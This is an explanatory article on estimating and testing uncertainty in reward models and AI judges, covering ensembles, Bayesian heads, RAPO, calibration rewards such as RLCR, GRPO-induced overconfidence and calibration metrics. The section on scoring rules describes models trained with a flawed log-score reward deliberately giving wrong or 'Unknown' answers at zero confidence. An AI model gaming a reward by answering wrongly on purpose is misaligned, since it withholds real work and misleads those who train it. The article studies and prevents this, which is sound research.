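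The free constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each member's overall average score doesn't fully remove it. A safer method is to score several responses to the same prompt, subtract each member's average over those responses, and then measure the spread across members. A developer can also compare the members' predicted preference probabilities, in which the constant cancels.

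Even the variance of the gap can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. It is lower on hard chat prompts than on ordinary ones, although the better response is harder to identify on the hard prompts. One possible reason is that the members' scores are on different scales. If one member's scores are multiplied by 1.5, a gap of 4 becomes 6 but a gap of 0.5 becomes only 0.75, so the members seem to agree more on pairs with close scores.

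### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head calculates ignorance from the training inputs. The developer freezes the reward model and treats only the weights of its final layer as uncertain. Let d be the list of differences between two responses' features, where the features are the final layer's inputs. The variance of the predicted gap is then approximately

dᵀ A⁻¹ d, where A = cI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

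The sum runs over the training comparisons, and each part has a simple job:

- cI is the prior (I is the identity matrix). Before any comparisons, each weight has a variance of 1/c.
- dᵢdᵢᵀ adds information about the features on which the two responses in comparison i differ.
- pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the outcome, weights that information. It is 0.25 for an even contest and close to 0 for a foregone conclusion, because a vote that we could have predicted teaches us little.
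- A⁻¹ turns the accumulated information into a variance, and d selects the features that matter for the new pair.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and humour, and c = 1. The dataset has 400 evenly matched comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in brevity and not at all in humour. These add 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the information about brevity, for a total of 101. A new pair that differs by 1 only in brevity has a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, while a pair that differs by 1 only in humour has a variance of 1. Another 400 comparisons of the same kind would roughly halve the first variance and leave the second at 1, which is the right behaviour for a measure of ignorance.

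For ratings, the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) becomes 1/v, where v is the label variance, and the features of single responses replace the feature differences. Noisier ratings therefore reduce the uncertainty more slowly, so a developer can combine this head with a variance head that estimates v.

The impossibility argument does not apply to this method, because the method does not need a loss that rewards the right amount of epistemic uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level needs a prior, and this method has an explicit one. The constant c affects the answer, but because one prior covers the whole dataset, the influence of c fades wherever there is enough data.

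The formula also shows the offset problem. A constant feature, equal to 1 for every response, has a difference of 0 in every comparison, so its information stays at c. If we calculate the variance of a single score instead of a gap, this feature adds 1/c no matter how many comparisons we collect.

The main weakness is that the head assumes the frozen features are adequate. If a correct solution and one with a subtle arithmetic error have nearly identical features, their difference d is close to zero and so is the variance, even though the model cannot reliably score the correct one higher. An ensemble of fully fine-tuned models could in principle learn different features and disagree about such a pair.

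### Inference in a small subspace

A developer can treat more than the last layer as uncertain without modelling every weight separately. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train a reward model briefly and record how its weights move. They find the few directions that explain most of the movement and keep a normal distribution over positions along them. After each new comparison, they update this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The developer can then draw as many plausible reward models from the distribution as they want, without training each one.

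The method uses these models to choose the next comparison to label. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one model gives A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from a label is 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the gain is 0, because the vote is a toss-up under both models and another label would not help decide between them. The calculation uses preference probabilities, so offsets cannot distort it.

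Zhou and Biyik report that their method matched or beat four other Bayesian approaches in calibration and in how much it learned from each label, and ran much faster. They tested it on simulated control tasks, with networks far smaller than language models. The matrix of directions has one number per weight per direction, so 100 directions for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 800 billion numbers. For a language reward model, a developer would probably have to restrict the method to an adapter or a small head.

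### Lowering the risk of a worse policy

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the ten-model study, also derives a way to use the variance when training a policy. It defines risk as the chance that the trained policy is worse than the starting policy under the true reward, and it assumes that the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a known covariance. Training maximises the reward within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy can move. For small steps, the trust region with the lowest risk uses the covariance of the errors to restrict movement more in directions where the reward is less certain.

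This exact method is impractical for language models, so the study tests a simpler version called RAPO. It keeps the usual trust region and replaces the reward R of each response with

(R − c) / σ²

where σ² is the variance across the ensemble and c is now the average reward for the prompt, with doubtful responses counting less. Suppose that three responses have rewards of 4, 3 and 1 and variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Then c is 2.12, and the new scores are 0.47, 1.76 and −2.24. The first response had the highest reward, but training now favours the second, because its reward is much more certain.

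The main experiments used an ensemble of twenty reward models with 1 billion parameters each. A separate reward model based on human preferences played the role of the true reward. The table shows the risk for two policies at the smallest and largest trust regions:

| Policy and trust region | Ordinary reward | Reward minus 0.1σ² | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
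| Pythia 1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

For Qwen with the largest trust region, ordinary training made the policy worse more often than not, and RAPO almost eliminated the problem. Subtracting a small multiple of the variance hardly helped. The main experiments don't test RAPO with the variances shuffled among responses, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from knowing which scores are doubtful.

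Offsets could also weaken RAPO. In the exact method they cancel, because the changes in a policy's probabilities on one prompt add up to zero. RAPO leaves out the correlations between responses, so they don't cancel there. Suppose two responses have variances of 0.1 and 1 without the offsets, and the offsets add 4 to both. The variances become 4.1 and 5, so the second is only about 1.2 times the first instead of ten times. Centring each member's scores within a prompt before calculating σ² would avoid this.

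Lower risk doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) note in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, that ignoring the variance may yield a higher reward when the reward model is accurate. RAPO makes most sense when a developer would accept a smaller improvement for a lower chance of making the model worse.

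## Training a judge to state its confidence

Many reward models are now language models that reason in writing and then give a verdict, such as "response A is better" or "this answer is wrong". Such a judge can also state its confidence, but without special training the number is usually too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right.

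Gradient descent can directly adjust the number a variance head outputs. A judge that writes its confidence does so after sampling a chain of words, and gradients do not pass through the sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for each sampled response. If the reward includes a proper scoring rule, the judge maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

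### Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed the best-known version, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

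The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

For an answer that is right with probability p, the average works out to

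p² − (q − p)²

which contains both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove. The second term disappears only at q = p, so the best confidence is the true one. What remains, p², grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

The incentive to improve is weak on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

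### How a scoring rule can reward a wrong answer

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but if it replaces the Brier score, the second part of the theorem no longer holds. A right answer given with confidence q then earns 1 + log q, and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). An answer that is right half the time, with an honest confidence of 0.5, earns 0.5 + log 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns log 1 = 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this holds for every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

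Avoiding the problem requires that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Under RLCR the difference is 2q, which is never negative. Under the log score it is 1 + log(q/(1 − q)), which is negative for any confidence below 0.27. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but cannot remove it, because log q falls without limit as q approaches 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule. The correctness reward must also be large enough relative to the bound. If we double the Brier term, answers with honest confidence below one half earn less than zero on average.

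Tan and colleagues show that only the score for right answers needs a bound. Their hybrid rule gives a judge with stated confidence q a score of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, yet a right answer never scores less than a wrong one. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, overstating the confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected score almost three times as much as understating it by 0.2. This might suit a judge whose overconfidence is dangerous.

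They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several of these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some source texts removed, and on hard problems from a mathematics dataset:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
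| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score with 5.3 times the weight on correctness | 62.7% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
| Hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 29.2% |

Under the two faulty rewards, accuracy fell proportionally more on the hard HotpotQA questions, as expected from the algebra. Late in training, some responses were only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Giving correctness 5.3 times the weight leaves the wrong incentive only at confidences below about 0.5%, which a developer can rule out by clipping the confidence. The hybrid lost a lot of accuracy in mathematics even though its incentives are sound, so training does not always reach a safe optimum.

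Damani and colleagues saw the collapse in a toy task, where a model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer almost every time. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, which reached 59.5% accuracy when trained with the log score and 62.1% with RLCR. The risk of collapse seems to depend on the model and on how often it can answer correctly.

### Accuracy and calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

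For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence. The "classifier" is a second model of the same size, trained only to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
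|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones it still had the lowest error, but that error was 0.21, which is large for anyone who wants to act on a stated confidence of 0.8. After training on mathematics, the error on familiar problems fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10 with RLCR, which only equalled the classifier's error. On five other datasets it fell from 0.49 to 0.25, with slightly lower accuracy (50.9% against 52.5%). The error of a newer 8-billion-parameter model fell less on HotpotQA, from 0.36 to 0.23.

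The reward affected error much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Adding that instruction lowered the correctness-trained model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Rewarding Doubt: training only the confidence

A developer can also keep the log score and prevent the model from changing its answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first and then treats the answer as fixed text. If q is the model's stated confidence, clipped slightly away from 0 and 1, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Training adjusts only how the model writes its confidence, so the reward no longer encourages deliberately wrong answers.

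Without this separation, rewarding calibration alone can ruin accuracy. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score to the whole response with no correctness term, calibration was perfect but accuracy fell to zero.

On the trivia questions used for training, *Rewarding Doubt* reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A classifier that used the model's internal state had about the same error, but the written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.86 against 0.82). The calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11, but did not improve on common-sense questions (0.28 before, 0.29 after).

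Training the confidence separately may leave it less well calibrated. Damani and colleagues did this with the Brier score, starting from their correctness-trained model, and got a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. Separate training is still sensible for a judge whose verdicts are already good, because it cannot make them worse.

Stated confidence can also be trained without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) directly trains the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, using a version of the Brier score that is lowest when all the probability is on the token closest to the true chance of success.

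### How the training algorithm can undo the rule

A proper reward does not guarantee honest confidence if the training algorithm distorts the reward. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that this division makes models very overconfident about uncertain outcomes.

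Two samples are enough to see why. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A, and the judge states a 0.7 chance that A wins in one sample and 0.9 in the other. A single annotator's vote then determines both log scores:

| Vote | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.25 in favour of 0.9 |
| A loses (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 | 1.10 in favour of 0.7 |

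On average, the honest 0.7 scores higher than 0.9 by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.15. But after dividing by the standard deviation, two samples are always exactly one standard deviation above and below their mean, so they differ by 2 whichever way the vote goes. The 0.9 then scores higher on average by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. In larger groups, too, the division shrinks the rare, heavy penalties most.

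Bereket and Leskovec trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both leave out this division.

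### Scoring a confidence at every step

A judge may also have to follow a long task, such as an agent booking a flight, and say at each step how likely the task is to succeed. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for this:

w₁ S(F₁, Y) + w₂ S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

Here F_t is the probability of eventual success stated at step t, Y is the final outcome, S is a strictly proper score, and the weights w_t are positive and fixed in advance. The paper proves that the whole score is strictly proper, so only reporting the true probability at every step maximises the expected score. The default weights emphasise early steps. For three steps, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

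Simpler summaries don't have this property. Scoring only the last confidence puts no constraint on the earlier ones, and scoring the average can reward a false report. If the true chance is 0.5 at the first of two steps and 0.7 at the second, honest reports average 0.6. A judge that has already stated 0.5 would do better to state 0.9 at the second step, because that raises the average to 0.7, the true chance at that step.

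Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 customer-service tasks. The agent's stated confidences were mostly between 0.90 and 1.00. Adjusting them afterwards with a simple fitted curve barely changed how well they ranked successes above failures, but it improved the log version of the score by 5.67. Even so, the adjusted confidences scored only 0.008 better than a constant forecast of the average success rate, so they contained very little information about individual tasks.

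The Trajectory Proper Score is an evaluation tool, and Raghu and colleagues did not train a model with it. It should suit a judge that only observes, since such a judge cannot change the outcome. An agent rewarded with this score for its own forecasts might prefer plans whose outcome is clear early over plans that are more likely to succeed.

### From answers to verdicts

A judge that compares two responses has fewer ways to exploit the reward than a model that answers questions. A question has endless answers that are sure to be wrong, but a judge that gives A a 60% chance of winning can only switch to B, which has a 40% chance. The judge can therefore write a single number, the probability that an annotator prefers A, and a value above 0.5 counts as a verdict for A. The Brier or log score is then enough of a reward on its own, and it also encourages better reasoning. A judge that always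 writes 0.5 averages a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one that can honestly write 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.09.

The danger returns if the judge can avoid committing to an answer, for example by giving an unreadable verdict that counts as wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge whose training removes this option. An unreadable verdict earns −8, while every readable one earns at least −6 before a final adjustment for balance. The judge also scores both responses and loses reward when its scores differ from the labelled ones. The developers call this penalty "calibration", but it trains only the accuracy of the scores and doesn't train the judge to report how uncertain they are.

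For rubrics, the judge could write one probability per criterion. For ratings from 0 to 4 it could write five.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) comes closest to this use. It fine-tuned judges to match the whole distribution of human preferences instead of a single verdict. This improved their calibration and made them much less sensitive to the order of the two responses.

### How calibrated AI judges are in use

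Most of the evidence on judges comes from corrections applied after training. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses the Brier score to train a small linear layer on a reasoning judge's internal state, without training the judge further. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge that outputs the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. It adjusts these probabilities with two numbers fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then uses the adjusted judge to train a small policy.

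Calibration is rarely measured on the responses a policy writes during training. On 25,600 such responses, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same language model (0.141). But when the policy trained only on problems it mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right.

A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this. The share was 36% in the data used for the adjustment and 17% on the hard problems, so a response that looks equally typical of right and wrong answers has a 0.36 chance of being right in the first set and 0.17 in the second. If the judge should give a response a confidence of 0.5 in the adjustment data, it should give a similar response about 0.27 on the hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the two numbers on about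 a hundred labelled hard answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how such adjustments transfer between domains, points out that the problem can occur even without a policy that exploits the judge.

In simulations in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), higher confidence became a less reliable sign of human agreement as the judge chose among more responses. A confidence threshold that works for choosing between two responses may therefore fail for choosing the best of 64.

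### Honest about the labellers

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with checkable answers. Open-ended text has only human labels, so a well-trained judge's confidence matches how often the labellers would agree with it. If 80% of labellers overlook a mistake in a fluent answer and prefer it, the honest confidence in that answer is 0.8. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model or another AI judge could decide which answers count as correct. The confidence would then predict that model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

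Training on majority votes makes a judge overstate the share of people who prefer A, as it does with any reward model. Evaluating against majority votes can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on every pair. Two random people agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always picks A agrees with the majority of five people 68% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, comparing judges against pooled labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass humans.

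Even when a judge is trained on individual votes, a stated confidence of 0.6 could reflect either divided opinion or the judge's own ignorance. A developer who needs to tell the two apart still needs repeated votes on the same pair.

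## Checking whether the reported uncertainty is right

A developer can test a finished reward model without knowing which loss was used to train it. The tests need new human judgements of the kind of response the model will later score, on prompts that were not used in training.

The test data should also record each person's answer separately, because a model that matches majority votes overstates how many individuals agree with the majority. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between two targets: one label per item and the full distribution of people's answers. It points out that earlier studies of calibration under distribution shift changed only the inputs.

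### Ten invented predictions

The numbers in this table are invented. In each row, the model picks one of two responses to a prompt and gives the probability that an annotator will agree. It also gives the chosen response a score from 0 to 4, with a variance. One new annotator then votes on the pair, another rates the chosen response, and five more ratings show roughly how much people disagree.

| Row | Stated chance of winning | Vote | Score | Reported variance | New rating | Squared error | Variance of five other ratings |
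|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | won | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | won | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | won | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | won | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | lost | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | won | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | lost | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | won | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.6 | lost | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
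| 10 | 0.6 | lost | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.0 |

Ten predictions are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.

### Step 1: preference probabilities

The first test is a reliability diagram. The developer groups the pairs by stated probability and plots how often the favoured response won in each group against the group's average stated probability. If the stated probabilities are honest, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the favoured responses won 80% of the time when the model gave them a probability of 0.9 and 40% of the time when it gave them 0.6, so both points lie below the diagonal and the model is overconfident.

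The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap, weighted by group size. In this example, the ECE is (5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2)/10 = 0.15.

A useless report can have an ECE of zero. The favoured response won six times out of ten, so a model that always said 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, although its report would no longer distinguish safe verdicts from doubtful ones. The Brier and logarithmic scores, for which lower is better, reveal the difference:

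| Report | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 |

The model's probabilities are miscalibrated but still more informative than the constant prediction. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report the ECE of their judges but don't use it to decide which one is better. Even perfect probabilities rarely bring proper scores to zero, so it helps to compare a model's score with that of a constant prediction.

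The ECE also depends on the number of groups and is too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 pairs, the observed share of wins will differ from 0.6 by about 0.04 on average. A developer who measures an ECE of 0.04 with groups of that size has no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

#### More than two responses

A reward model can be well calibrated on pairs but poorly calibrated when it chooses among several responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose six possible rankings are equally likely. A model assigns probability 1/3 to the ranking A, B, C, the same to C, B, A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. This correctly gives each response a 50% chance of beating any other. But it also gives A a 5/12 chance of being the best, when the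 true chance is 1/3. A developer who uses best-of-N selection should therefore also test the model's stated probability that the chosen response is the best.

#### What the votes leave open

None of these scores can be used to check a Thurstone model's gap in mean scores and its spread separately, because votes determine only the ratio of the two. Doubling every gap and every spread would not change any number in the small table above.

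A model can do well on this test without reporting a spread. *WildReward* (2026) converts the difference between two scores to a probability with Platt scaling, which fits the slope and offset of a logistic function. On a standard benchmark, its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 3% on average.

### Step 2: squared error divided by reported variance

Testing the variance itself requires ratings. For each response, the developer calculates

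(new rating − score)² / reported variance

If the reported variance equals the expected squared error, the ratio of squared error to reported variance averages 1. An average of 4 would mean that the reported standard deviations are about half of what they should be.

In the invented set, the ratio averages exactly 1, so the model passes the overall test, but it fails when we group the responses by reported variance. The average ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 where the model reported a variance of 0.5, and 1/2 = 0.5 where it reported 2. The model understates the low variances and overstates the high ones, and these errors cancel in the overall average. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) recommends this grouped test and takes the square root of the ratio to measure the error in terms of standard deviation. The square roots here are about 1.22 and 0.71, so the reported standard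 deviations are about 18% too small in the first group and 41% too large in the second.

We could instead compare the average squared error (0.875) with the average variance (1.25). *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) favors the ratio because it keeps each error paired with its own variance. Swapping the two groups' variances would leave both averages unchanged but raise the average ratio from 1 to 1.19.

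#### One variance for everything

A model that reports 0.875 for all ten responses also has an average ratio of 1. Grouping the responses doesn't reveal the problem, because they all fall into one group. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, noticed that such a report gets a perfect result on their grouped test, so they also measure how widely the reported standard deviations vary. This second measure detects a constant report, but random variation would also pass it, so a developer needs both results.

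#### How many ratings the test needs

If the errors are normally distributed, the average of n ratios is typically off by √(2/n), which is 0.1 for a group of 200 and 0.63 for a group of five. The invented results of 1.5 and 0.5, from groups of five, could therefore both be due to chance.

Real errors can be far from normally distributed. A response with a reported variance of 0.01 and an error of 1 has a ratio of squared error to variance of 100, which is enough to double the average across 100 responses if the other ratios are around 1. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that with heavy-tailed ratios, standard confidence intervals became reliable only at about 1,000 points per group. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses bootstrapping instead of a test that assumes normal errors. The developer repeatedly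 samples the test responses with replacement and measures how much the average ratio changes. If several responses share a prompt, their errors are probably related, so it is safer to sample whole prompts, each with all its responses.

#### Models trained on comparisons

A model trained only on comparisons doesn't produce scores on the rating scale, so the developer must first convert them. One way is to fit a straight line from scores to ratings on separate data, then multiply each variance by the square of the line's slope. The unit then comes from the ratings, because comparisons can't supply one. The test can still show whether the variances have the right proportions, and a model that uses different scales on different prompts will often fail it.

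### Step 3: interval coverage

A 90% interval should contain 90% of new ratings. For a normal distribution, it extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the score. That is 1.16 for the responses with a variance of 0.5 and 2.33 for those with a variance of 2. In the invented set, the intervals contain nine of the ten ratings, or 90%, but they contain four of the five in the first group and all five in the second. Coverage, like the average ratio, therefore needs checking within groups.

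A worse report could also pass this coverage check. A model could give nine responses in ten an interval from 0 to 4, which contains every possible rating, and the tenth an interval that contains no possible rating. Levi and colleagues show that this weakness is general. They gave a model random standard deviations unrelated to its errors, then applied a common correction that adjusts all the intervals together. The corrected intervals had the right coverage at every confidence level, although they still did not distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

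Coverage checks the shape of the distribution, which the ratio cannot do. Suppose half of the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, and the model correctly reports a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The ratio is exactly 1, but the 50% interval of the reported normal distribution runs from 1.65 to 4.35 and contains none of the ratings.

### Step 4: disagreement between annotators

Repeated ratings separate the two sources of squared error, disagreement between people and error in the score. In the invented set:

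| Reported variance | Average squared error | Average disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both variances are too high if the developer claims they measure disagreement, the second by a factor of 2.5. But the first, 0.5, is too low if the developer claims it measures the total error.

The last column estimates the squared error of the scores themselves. If the model also reports epistemic uncertainty, for example through an ensemble, this estimate is the number to compare it with. The estimate includes errors that all the ensemble's members share, which the spread among members would miss.

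Across the ten responses, the correlation between reported variance and disagreement is 0.74. This measures how well the model ranks responses by uncertainty, and it would still be 0.74 if every reported variance were a hundred times larger. Filtering experiments like those of Lou and colleagues wouldn't reveal such an error in scale either.

The correlation can be low even when the model's reported variances are right, because a variance calculated from five ratings is very imprecise. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed and the standard deviation of the true variances across responses is about half their average. Perfectly reported variances would then have a correlation of about 0.53 with variances calculated from five ratings per response, and about 0.81 with variances calculated from twenty. To estimate this maximum correlation on real data, the developer can split each response's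 annotators into two halves and correlate the variances of the two halves' ratings.

### Four reports on the same data

Applying the tests to several reports shows why no single test is enough. The last row gives the Gaussian likelihood loss, where lower is better.

| Test | Model's own variances | 0.875 for every response | Own variances × 4 | 0.75 and 1 for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
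| Average ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ratio by group | 1.5 and 0.5 | Only one group | 0.38 and 0.13 | 1 and 1 |
| Ratings inside the 90% interval | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correlation with disagreement | 0.74 | None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian likelihood loss | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.818 | 0.428 |

The model's own variances score worse on likelihood than a constant variance does, even though they rank the responses well. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) shows that the likelihood combines the average ratio with a term that favours small variances. The first two reports have the same average ratio, so their likelihoods differ only because of that term.

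Multiplying every variance by the same constant, the usual repair, would not help this model because the average ratio is already 1. The model needs a correction that also moves the high and low variances closer together, as in the last column. The results in that column are slightly too good because the same ten ratings were used to fit and test the correction. With real data, the developer should fit the correction on one set of responses and test it on another.

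### RewardUQ: four methods compared

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. It covers four methods that measure ignorance:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of low-rank weights | 4B |
| Dropout | 20 passes through a model trained by DPO, with random features switched off | 4B |
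| Bayesian linear head | A calculated distribution over the final layer's weights | 32B |

The models came from two families, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3 is a general-purpose series with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose the settings using UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested every model on RewardBench.

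#### Bounds and how to satisfy them

Each method reports a reward r and an uncertainty u, which *RewardUQ* turns into an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The researchers set β to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the interval's width depends partly on their choice. The intervals of two responses give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that one beats the other.

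The bound calibration error (EBCE) groups the lower bounds and averages

max(average lower bound − share of wins, 0)

over the groups. It counts each pair in both orders, so the upper bounds would give the same result. The error rises only when a bound is on the wrong side of the observed frequency. A model that says "between 0 and 1" about every pair therefore has an error of zero.

Very narrow bounds can also score quite well. If the bounds have no width, the lower bound equals the stated probability, and only overestimates count toward the bound error, which is then half the ECE. For the ten invented pairs, the bound error is 0.075. A model with an ECE of 0.02 would have a bound error of 0.01 without reporting any uncertainty.

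Offsets widen the bounds without raising the error. In the earlier example, all three ensemble members score A above B by 1, but offsets alone give each response's scores a standard deviation of 4. With β = 2, the interval is 1 to 17 for A and 0 to 16 for B, so the bounds on the probability are practically 0 and 1. To limit this, *RewardUQ* trains both kinds of ensemble with a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero.

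#### The ranking score

A second metric discourages useless bounds. *RewardUQ* calls a verdict confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. It then calculates

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the shares of right and wrong verdicts, and CT and CF are the shares that are also confident. With bounds from 0 to 1, no verdict is confident and the score is 0.

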